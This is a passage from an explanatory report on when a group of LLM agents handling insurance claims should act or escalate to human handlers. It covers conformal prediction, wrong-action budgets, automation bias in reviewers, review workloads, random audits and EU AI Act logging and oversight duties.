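| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged, conformal | Right consensus flagged, conformal | Wrong consensus flagged, plain 0.95 | Right consensus flagged, plain 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
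| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 77.8% | 10.5% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 69.0% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 60.0% | 6.3% |
| All eight | 81.9% | 31.9% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

In law, the rule caught nearly every error because it flagged nearly everything. The agents had often given the right answer almost no probability, which pushed q up to 0.997, so any option with a pooled probability of at least 0.003 stayed in the set. The average set contained 6.9 of the ten options, which hardly narrows the choice for a reviewer.

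In mathematics, by contrast, the rule missed most of the agents' shared errors. Their majority vote was right on 94.2% of the questions, so the system could act on almost all of them and still come close to 95% coverage. With q at 0.74, it acted unless a second answer reached 0.26, which rarely happened when all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. The guarantee held about as well as the target allows, yet the system acted on 31 of the 35 wrong-consensus cases. A coverage target limits how many errors get through, but it doesn't require the rule to catch any particular share of them.

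### Did it beat a plain threshold?

Across all subjects, the plain 0.95 threshold flagged 79.4% of wrong-consensus cases. Of two other simple rules tuned on past questions, a threshold on the leading probability flagged 79.7% and a threshold on entropy flagged 80.0%.

The conformal rule had a small lead over the plain 0.95 threshold. It caught about 15 more errors but escalated about 175 more correct answers, which comes to nearly 13 extra reviews per extra error caught. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, as in the insurer's earlier example, those reviews cost more than they save. In mathematics, the plain threshold was clearly better. It caught 17 more errors than the conformal rule, with about three extra reviews for each.

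Wang and colleagues accept that simple rules can do as well as their method. They think its distinctive value is the guarantee and the list of candidate answers it gives the reviewer. That list could be useful in chemistry, where it averaged 1.8 answers, but much less so in law.

They also tested the stopping rule that the guarantee does not cover, under which the system acts in the first round that produces a single-answer set. In law, the system acted on only 6.2% of the questions. Its reported accuracy was 90.0%, far above the 67.9% for stopping as soon as the agents agreed. But the 90.0% excludes questions settled in the last round and is based on only about 30 questions, 27 of them answered correctly.

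Stopping early did little visible harm overall. A calculation from the published rates shows that wrong actions before the last round affected about 5% of the questions or fewer in every subject. But on LogiQA, a larger set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 91.0% on cases the system settled in round one to about 81% on those it settled in rounds three and four.

### A budget for wrong actions

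*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that lets the system stop at any round. The operator sets a wrong-action budget β, the highest acceptable probability of acting wrongly. The study shares its lead authors, all three models and some of its questions with *From Debate to Decision*, so it isn't independent evidence.

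After each round, the system reduces the deliberation to two numbers, the pool's top probability and its margin over the runner-up. It then finds the k past deliberations with the most similar numbers at the same round and calculates how often their leading answers were right. That share may be too optimistic, so the system subtracts two corrections to get a cautious lower bound:

L = share right − b − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

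Here b allows for the past deliberations being similar but not identical. The last term allows for luck in a sample of k cases, where δ is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. The 12 is the number of combinations of four rounds and three sample sizes (128, 256 and 512). Because the correction covers all of them at once, the system can use whichever sample size gives the highest L and stop at any round where L is high enough.

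Suppose the leading answer was right in 502 of the 512 most similar past claims, or 98.0%. With b = 0.03 and δ = 0.03, L is 0.980 − 0.030 − 0.076, or about 0.87. Whether that is enough depends on the budget, which has three parts:

β = δ + ε + r.

| Part | What it pays for | Value in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The past cases made L too high by chance | 0.03 |
| ε | The two numbers leave out something that matters | 0.02 |
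| r | Errors that remain when L is sound | β − 0.05 |

The system acts when L is at least 1 − r. With a budget of 0.20, r is 0.15 and L meets the threshold of 0.85, so the insurer acts on the claim. With a budget of 0.15, the threshold is 0.90, which L does not meet, so the claim goes to a handler.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The past and new cases must come from the same source and be independent of each other. The system must calculate its two numbers and its answer only from the deliberation so far, which is easy to ensure. It is harder to ensure that b is large enough to cover the differences between similar cases and that ε is large enough to cover the information lost in the summary. If either of these last two assumptions fails, the probability of the failure is added to the budget.

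The last assumption is the most doubtful for a deliberation. The system would treat two claims as the same case if both had a top probability of 0.60 and a margin of 0.30, even if only one had an unanswered objection about the invoice date. Wang and colleagues checked for lost information by comparing predictions from two numbers with predictions from four. The largest gap among the cases acted on was 0.021, just above the 0.02 they had allowed. But all four numbers came from the same pooled probabilities, so the check could not show what the agents' arguments would have added. The researchers say that such checks can reveal that an assumption is wrong but can't prove that it holds.

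### What does using 9–12% of the budget mean?

The researchers tested the rule on six sets of questions:

| Questions | Errors if the system always acts | Budget | Share acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
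| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

On the first four, wrong actions used 9–12% of the budget. This share is low largely because of how the researchers chose the budget. They tried different sizes on training data and chose the one that allowed the most automation while wrong actions used no more than 10% of it. Every budget in the table is also larger than the error rate of a system that always acts, so an insurer that let its agents decide every claim would also have stayed within budget.

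The low usage mainly shows that the rule is very cautious. On MMLU-Pro, an operator would have to declare a 38% chance of wrong action acceptable to get an actual rate of 4.4%, which would be hard to explain to a regulator. If it declared a budget closer to what it really wanted, it would get very little automation:

| Budget | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | LogiQA | GPQA and MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
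| 15% | 29.8% | 74.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 80.3% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 64.1% | 84.0% | 97.3% | 22.2% | 0% |

With a budget of 10%, the system didn't act on any case in the four sets with reported results for that budget, because L couldn't reach the required 0.95. Even if the agents had been right in all 512 similar cases and b were zero, L would be only 1 − 0.076 = 0.924. With these settings, no group of agents could act on a budget below about 13%, however accurate it was. To act at 10%, the system would need roughly 1,200 similar past cases, and the agents would have to have been right in all of them.

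On ARC, the agents were wrong about 5% of the time, yet with a 15% error budget the rule sent every question to a human. If a 15% error rate was acceptable, this review was unnecessary. A larger log of past cases lets the rule escalate fewer questions. On MMLU-Pro with the same budget, cutting the log from 5,319 cases to 1,329 reduced the share of questions acted on without human review from 26.8% to 0.1%.

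Tying the budget to the agents' error rate can also allow more errors where the agents do worse. When Wang and colleagues applied their MMLU-Pro multiplier to each subject separately, law got a budget of 80%. The system acted on 74.3% of the law questions and was wrong on 27% of those. Mathematics, where the agents were most accurate, got a budget of 14%, and the system escalated every question. An insurer should base its budget on what errors cost, because poor performance on a type of claim is no reason to accept more errors there.

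A plain confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same share of cases, again did about as well as the new rule. Its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the rule's on all four sets where the rule was active. The researchers say they aimed to turn a declared budget into a rule before deployment, without searching for a threshold on each task. The observed rate of wrong actions stayed below the budget in every test, but the budgets were loose enough to make that easy.

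### Limiting errors among the cases the system decides

Coverage and wrong-action budgets both measure errors as a share of all cases. A customer whose claim the system refused probably cares more about how often its automatic refusals are wrong.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that guarantees a limit on errors for single language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. The operator chooses a target, such as 80% agreement with human judges, and collects past comparisons with human verdicts. The method starts with the strictest confidence threshold and calculates a cautious upper bound on the disagreement rate among the cases that pass. It lowers the threshold step by step as long as the bound meets the target. Cases below the final threshold go to a stronger model or remain undecided. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the method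 guaranteed over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

Under the cautious bound, the insurer would need 59 past decisions above the threshold with no errors, or 153 with three errors, to be 95% confident that at most 5% of its automatic decisions are wrong. These numbers are too low if it tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one, so the method tests thresholds in a fixed order.

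The three guarantees differ as follows:

| Method | What it limits | When the system may act |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Cases whose right answer is missing from the set, as a share of all cases | At a round fixed in advance |
| Wrong-action budget | Wrong actions, as a share of all cases | At any round |
| Jung and colleagues | Errors among the cases decided | After a single model's judgment |

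The last method also works with several models. The insurer could apply it to their pooled probability after the final round, if it has enough past claims with known outcomes. This is probably the most useful of the three methods for most insurers, because it limits the error rate that customers and auditors will ask about.

All three methods count an answer as correct if it matches the records. If the recorded answers are handlers' rulings, the guarantee limits disagreement with the handlers, including on claims the handlers got wrong.

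### When the claims or the agents change

Each guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing systematic would distinguish a new claim shuffled in among the old ones. A hailstorm, a new type of policy or a wave of organized fraud can break this condition.

Suppose the right answer stays in the set for 98% of routine claims and 80% of unusual ones. If one claim in six is unusual, average coverage is (5 × 98% + 80%) / 6 = 95%, and the insurer meets its target. After a storm, half of the claims are unusual and coverage falls to 89%, even though neither the agents nor the threshold has changed. Customers with unusual claims had only 80% coverage all along. Computing q separately for each type of claim would fix both problems, but the insurer would need enough past cases of each type.

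The choice of past cases can break exchangeability even if nothing changes later. If the insurer uses only escalated claims, it sets q from cases that are harder than average, and the rule will usually escalate too much. This is another reason to have people judge a random sample of the automatic decisions.

A model update also makes the old scores unusable. The insurer can recalibrate without waiting for new claims by running the new agents on old claims whose right answers it already knows, provided the log contains everything the original agents received. For 500 claims, three agents and two rounds, that takes 3,000 model calls and no extra work for the handlers.

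Neither study by Wang and colleagues tested an old threshold on a new mix of cases or on updated agents. *From Debate to Decision* replaced Qwen-3 32B with Amazon Nova Pro, but computed new thresholds for the new group. The rule then flagged 77.4% of wrong-consensus cases in five subjects. In physics, coverage was only 90.5% to 92.6% against a target of 95%. That shortfall is large compared with the variation of 1.0 to 1.3 points between random splits with the original agents, and the paper does not explain it. The insurer therefore needs to recalibrate, but should still check the result.

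A modest random sample is enough to detect a large drop. If the prediction sets contained the right answer for 89% of 200 randomly chosen claims, the rate would be almost four standard errors below 95%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Would stronger agents make the guarantees more useful?

The agents in both studies are well behind today's frontier models, and it isn't obvious that better agents would help. Suppose they are right on 96% of claims. A system that always acts would be wrong on 4%, so it would meet a 95% coverage target without flagging anything. The mathematics results already came close to this. The insurer would have to choose a stricter target to catch the remaining errors.

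Strict targets worked badly in *From Debate to Decision*. With a 99% target, q is determined by the worst 1% of past cases, in which the agents had often agreed confidently on a wrong answer and given the right one almost no probability. By the last round, the average set contained 9.2 of ten options in law and 4.0 in mathematics, and the system never acted on a law question. Debate made this worse in most subjects by making the agents more confident on the questions they still got wrong. More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, so a group of frontier models might agree on a wrong answer less often but with even less warning when it happens.

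All the tests of groups also used multiple-choice questions. The insurer's choice between paying, refusing and asking for documents fits that format, but deciding how much to pay or what to write to the customer doesn't, because those decisions have no fixed list of answers from which to build a set. Wang and colleagues suggest generating a list of candidate answers and then filtering it. However, the generated list could omit the right answer, and their current guarantee doesn't cover that error.

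## What happens when a case reaches a human reviewer?

Escalation reduces errors only if the reviewer decides better than the agents would have. In experiments, mostly with doctors, people correct many of an AI system's mistakes but sometimes abandon their own correct answers when the system disagrees. Review also takes time, so a rule that escalates too many cases produces a backlog. And because people see only the escalated cases, errors the agents make with confidence above the threshold can go unnoticed for months.

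### What the reviewer should receive

For the €3,200 claim, the handler's screen could show this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Open options | Pay, refuse, ask for documents |
| Reason for escalation | Pooled confidence of 0.60, below the threshold; one unanswered objection |
| Best case for paying | The claim form and the invoice describe the same damage |
| Best case for refusing | The invoice predates the accident |
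| Dissent | Agent C lowered its confidence in paying from 0.70 to 0.50; A and B did not respond |
| Full log | Links to every entry, with the documents each agent had |

The reason for escalation tells the handler where to start, in this case by calling the garage.

The idea of giving the best case for each side comes from *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025). Their system reads medical reports, handles the clear ones and defers the uncertain ones to a person. The person can get the model's top reasons for and against the diagnosis, one of each, with every deferred report.

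Dissent is easy to lose when software combines several votes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes agents that check proposed changes to cloud systems. Each agent signs a separate record of its vote, confidence and reasons, along with hashes of the proposal and the evidence. A lone rejection therefore stays readable even if the majority approves.

A model could write the handover, but its summary might omit the decisive objection, so each line should link to the log entry behind it. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a broadly similar interface for discussions between a person and several models. One panel shows the full dialogue, and another shows a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments. Twelve test users liked it, but the researchers asked only for opinions and did not measure whether the interface improved decisions.

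### Which explanations help?

The best evidence on explanation formats comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats:

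| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked-list result should concern the insurer, because a prediction set looks much like a ranked list. A handler who sees "1. Pay, 2. Refuse" may simply take the first option. Listing the options in a fixed order, without probabilities, might reduce this risk, though the experiment did not test that format.

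The 12.2-point advantage may overstate the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a diagnosis with a faulty explanation as one with a sound explanation, so they may not have checked the reasoning closely.

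Other studies are less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a model sharply reduced its benefit to physicians, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore that benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations also did not protect clinicians from biased advice.

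The difference may depend on how easily people can check an explanation. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. The handler can check an invoice date in a minute. She can't quickly check a statement that the damage "looks consistent with a low-speed collision", but it may still persuade her.

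Strong and colleagues tested their guidance on 20 biomedical researchers who were not spinal specialists. Each judged the 30 reports the model was least certain about, roughly 5% of the test set. They saw the model's guidance only when their answer differed from the model's, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone.

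This is promising for escalation because it tested only uncertain cases. But it was a small pilot without a separate control group, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. Participants who made the same mistake as the model never saw the argument against it, a gap in the design that the insurer should avoid.

Neither Spitzer and colleagues nor Strong and colleagues isolated the effect of showing a confidence score. The score adds little for an escalated claim, because the handler already knows it was low. The insurer could leave it out of what the handler sees first.

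### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily and discount evidence against it. People may act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the insurer's case, a handler might approve a bad payment because the agents recommended it, or overlook a forged signature because no agent mentioned it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% without the planted errors and 73.3% with them, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage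 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice but not whether physicians would do better without AI.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The insurer's agents would build trust in the same way if they were usually right.

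Evidence can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

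The results depended heavily on whether the physicians thought that the sources supported the AI's answer:

| | No source seemed to support it | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right: kept their own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the table shows only an association. Still, the insurer should let the handler open the invoice instead of relying on an agent's quotation from it.

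Another common precaution is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. Deciding first is therefore only a partial remedy, but it does record what the reviewer thought before the advice could influence her.

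How much AI advice sways human reviewers varies. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, a classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

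The insurer could have the handler read the documents and the arguments on both sides, record a provisional decision, and only then see which answer the agents favored. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than this advice implies. The trial also didn't show that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. Insurance handlers could behave differently from doctors, and a unanimous panel of three agents might be more persuasive than the single adviser used in most of this research.

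### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because they receive too many, particularly irrelevant ones. Most of the evidence comes from hospital software. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can override more than 90% of some medication alerts, and overriding can become a habit that makes them miss important ones.

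In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed 1.27 million reminders shown to 112 clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more would roughly halve acceptance (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a further 10% drop in acceptance.

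Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the months. The study was observational, so busy or complicated visits may explain part of the pattern. But it suggests that the insurer should worry less about the number of claims per handler than about the number of requests per claim. If the agents send separate requests about the date, the garage and the amount, they interrupt the handler three times for one decision. A single request with all three questions would probably work better.

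*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. An overridden alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have had a good reason to ignore it.

For escalated claims, the danger is that handlers will approve whatever the agents propose. A good threshold makes this more likely. At a threshold of 0.90, the agents are right about many of the claims they escalate, so approval is usually correct and checking seems pointless. He and Yu assert that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless, but they give no measurements. The insurer can measure how careful its own handlers are by mixing old claims with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

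### Twenty hours of review a day

Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 claims a day and escalates 200 of them. At six minutes each, review takes

200 × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours.

If a handler can spend six hours a day on reviews, the insurer needs four handlers. If recording a provisional decision adds two minutes per claim, total daily review time rises to almost 27 hours, and the insurer needs five.

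With only three handlers, the insurer can review 180 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 20 working days, 400 customers are waiting, though a hailstorm could create the same backlog in an afternoon. Clearing it would take all three handlers more than two days with no new work coming in.

Handlers can respond by working faster, but in the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors from overturned judgments larger, while the rate of overturned judgments stayed at about 7%. The insurer could also pay any claim that has waited for a week. This would be worse, because the claims the agents were least sure about would then be decided automatically.

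### Choosing cases when reviewers are scarce

It's tempting to review the least confident cases first. But if the insurer has time for only some reviews, it should compare expected losses:

| Decision | Confidence | Cost of an error | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a regular customer | 0.60 | €400 | €160 |
| Refuse a claim | 0.80 | €1,000 | €200 |
| Pay money nobody can recover | 0.90 | €3,200 | €320 |

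Here, ranking the three cases by confidence gives the reverse of ranking them by expected loss. If all three reviews take equally long and the reviewer is equally reliable on each, the reviewer should check the irrecoverable payment first.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule for cases that arrive one at a time. Sending a case to a reviewer costs her time and also delays the cases behind it. Let M(b) be the total of both costs when b cases are already waiting, and W the cost of an error. The system should escalate when

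p < 1 − M(b)/W,

where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is the cost rule for a perfect reviewer, except that M(b) replaces the fixed review cost. As the queue grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls.

In the experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without waiting costs, the confidence threshold would be 0.75. For the last case to arrive, the threshold is 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.35 with four cases waiting and 0.09 with seven. When the queue is nearly full, the system therefore acts on answers that are probably wrong.

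This minimizes the total cost but treats customers unequally. The insurer might send a claim with a confidence of 0.60 to a handler on Monday, but automatically pay or refuse one with the same confidence on Friday because the queue is longer. An auditor can explain the difference only if the log records the queue length and the threshold in force at the time. A fixed minimum threshold for serious decisions, such as refusals, would limit the unfairness, but the insurer would need enough staff to apply it on busy days.

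Which reviewer gets the case can matter too. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates how likely each expert is to make a mistake on a given case. It then assigns all the cases together to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. Training requires a verdict from only one expert per case, which is realistic for an insurer. The paper tests the method on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts, and Saketos and colleagues simulated reviewers who never made a mistake, so neither study shows how real staff would perform under such a rule.

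### The errors nobody reviews

No human reviews the 800 claims a day that the insurer doesn't escalate, so the log rarely reveals the agents' confident errors among them. As a result, the agents look more accurate than they are and the threshold stays too low.

Saketos and colleagues show how an overestimate of the agents' accuracy can become permanent. Suppose the agents are right 80% of the time at some confidence level, but the first ten reviewed answers at that level are all right. The chance of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The system now estimates its accuracy at 100% and stops escalating such cases, so it gets no more verdicts at that level and can't correct the estimate.

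Their method avoids this by starting with a pessimistic estimate and raising it only as verdicts accumulate. In a run of 100,000 cases with a fixed threshold of 0.90, it would need 133 correct answers in a row before it stopped escalating cases at a given confidence level. This caution was worthwhile on a set of medical exam questions. When all 20 answers sampled from a model agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for one small model and 68% for another. A system that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method. On two sets of math problems, where the score was more informative, taking it at face value worked about as well as the main method.

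Pessimism at the start doesn't protect against later changes, because the system gets no new verdicts on the cases it has learned to trust. Random checks do. If the insurer has people review 2% of its 800 automatic decisions, that is 16 a day and takes about 96 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, the checks find

16 × 0.03 = 0.48 errors a day,

or about one every two days. The system makes 24 errors a day, so the checks leave nearly all of them in place. Their purpose is to measure the error rate. After 20 working days, the insurer has 320 verdicts and can estimate a 3% rate to within about two percentage points in either direction. A single day without errors means little, since it happens 61% of the time.

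A plain random sample contains few cases of any rare type. If only 40 of the 800 decisions are refusals, the sample includes fewer than one a day. The insurer could instead check eight refusals and eight other decisions daily, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose that after 20 days it has found errors in 16 of 160 refusals (10%) and in 4 of 160 other decisions (2.5%). The overall error rate is

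(40 × 0.10 + 760 × 0.025) / 800 = 2.9%.

Simply dividing 20 errors by 320 checks would give 6.3%, more than twice the true estimate. The same correction applies when the insurer resets its threshold. With the plain 2% sample, each checked decision counts as 50 automatic decisions and each escalated claim counts once.

The person checking a case should not know what the system decided until she has reached her own verdict. If automation bias makes checkers miss a third of the errors, a true error rate of 3% looks like 2%.

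### Why the reviewer's reasons belong in the log

The log should record the handler's provisional decision, what she saw and in what order, her final decision and her reason for it. Without the provisional decision, a reader can't tell whether she approved the case independently or the agents persuaded her not to refuse it. Chanda and colleagues could count the 110 corrections and 23 harmful reversals only because they had recorded both the provisional and final answers.

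A reviewer's reasons show what needs fixing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of them, and the most common reason, given for 283, was that they would repeat the measurement. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others that the decision belonged to another doctor. The first problem calls for a better reading, the second for a fuller drug history and the third for a different recipient. Moving the alert's threshold would solve none of them. Similarly, the insurer can learn from "garage confirms misprinted date" that the agents' objection was reasonable but that they had no way to contact the garage.

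The insurer also treats the handler's ruling as the correct answer when it next sets its threshold, so her mistakes can raise the agents' measured accuracy. Suppose the agents are wrong on 60 of 200 escalated claims and the handlers approve 20 of those errors. The log then counts the agents as right on 160 claims (80%), when they were right on 140 (70%). The insurer can estimate this effect by having a second handler decide some of the same claims without seeing the first ruling or the agents' answer, and by logging both rulings.

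## What do laws and standards require of logs and human oversight?

So far, the insurer has been free to decide what to log and when to call a handler. The EU AI Act will limit that freedom with binding rules on logs and human oversight. But these rules don't apply before December 2027, and they don't mention messages between agents, private reasoning or a confidence threshold. Non-binding guidance from Singapore does call for reasoning traces.

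### Four articles of the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as biometric identification, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. An insurer that builds a group of agents for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer.

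| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The four rules probably wouldn't apply to the invented insurer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling car claims. If the insurer used the same agents to price health policies, the rules would apply.

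These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In September 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* still gave the two new dates.

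The Omnibus did not change the wording of the four articles, but it requires the European Commission to issue guidelines that cover Articles 12, 14 and 26. It also exempts systems already in use before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that started using its agents in November 2027 might therefore never have to keep logs under the Act. It is unclear whether replacing agent B's model would count as a significant change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

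The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the technologies that a testing body is qualified to assess, but the code does not create a duty to keep logs.

### What does Article 12 require in the log?

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that the system be able to record any events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

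Everyone else has to infer what to log from the purpose of the logs. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

Messages between agents seem to qualify in many cases. When the insurer paid a claim on an expired policy, agent B had repeated a wrong date from agent A. Without a record of their messages, the insurer could not detect that its agents copy each other's mistakes, a risk likely to recur. This reading is an inference from the article's purpose, though, and a provider could argue that a log of inputs and final votes is enough.

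The same argument applies to confidence scores if the system already uses them. An insurer that escalates cases that score below 0.65 needs the scores to check whether the threshold works. But Article 12 doesn't require a system to calculate a score. The case for logging private reasoning is weaker, because providers often withhold the text and it may omit the deciding factor.

Article 12 also doesn't require tampering to be detectable. Its wording would allow logs to be kept in a database table that staff can edit. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes making tampering detectable by anchoring hashes of selected events on a blockchain. Approvals, outside tool calls and exceptions to policy might be anchored immediately, and routine messages in batches. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and Brömme concedes that such evidence doesn't establish legal compliance,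 since a company can faithfully document a badly designed control.

Good logs would also help a provider meet the Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents. Brömme notes that providers of high-risk systems generally have at most 15 days under Article 73 to report such an incident after they learn of it. An insurer that first had to ask three suppliers for their records could easily miss that deadline.

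### What must the human be able to do?

Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, according to the passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. The remaining abilities, listed by DLA Piper, another law firm, are interpreting outputs, disregarding or overriding them, and interrupting the system.

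None of this requires a person to review every decision, or even those below a certain confidence. A provider could argue that it is enough for staff to watch a dashboard and be able to stop the system, if that is proportionate to the risk. Remote biometric identification is again the exception, because at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whatever the system's confidence.

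Article 14 requires that people can override the system, but neither it nor Article 12 explicitly requires a record of each override or a confidence score on the screen. Commentators read more into Article 14. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists the evidence a reviewer would look for, including a "confidence indication", extra steps before consequential actions, and a log of overrides. DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system, which is sound advice.

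A provider can easily formally satisfy the rule on automation bias by adding a warning to the manual and a slide to the training, but awareness may not prevent the bias, as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute and calls for more research on how people work with AI. Until there is more research, the share of planted errors that an insurer's handlers catch would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

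Two other rules matter to the invented insurer even if its agents aren't high-risk. Article 4 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires every provider and deployer to support its staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

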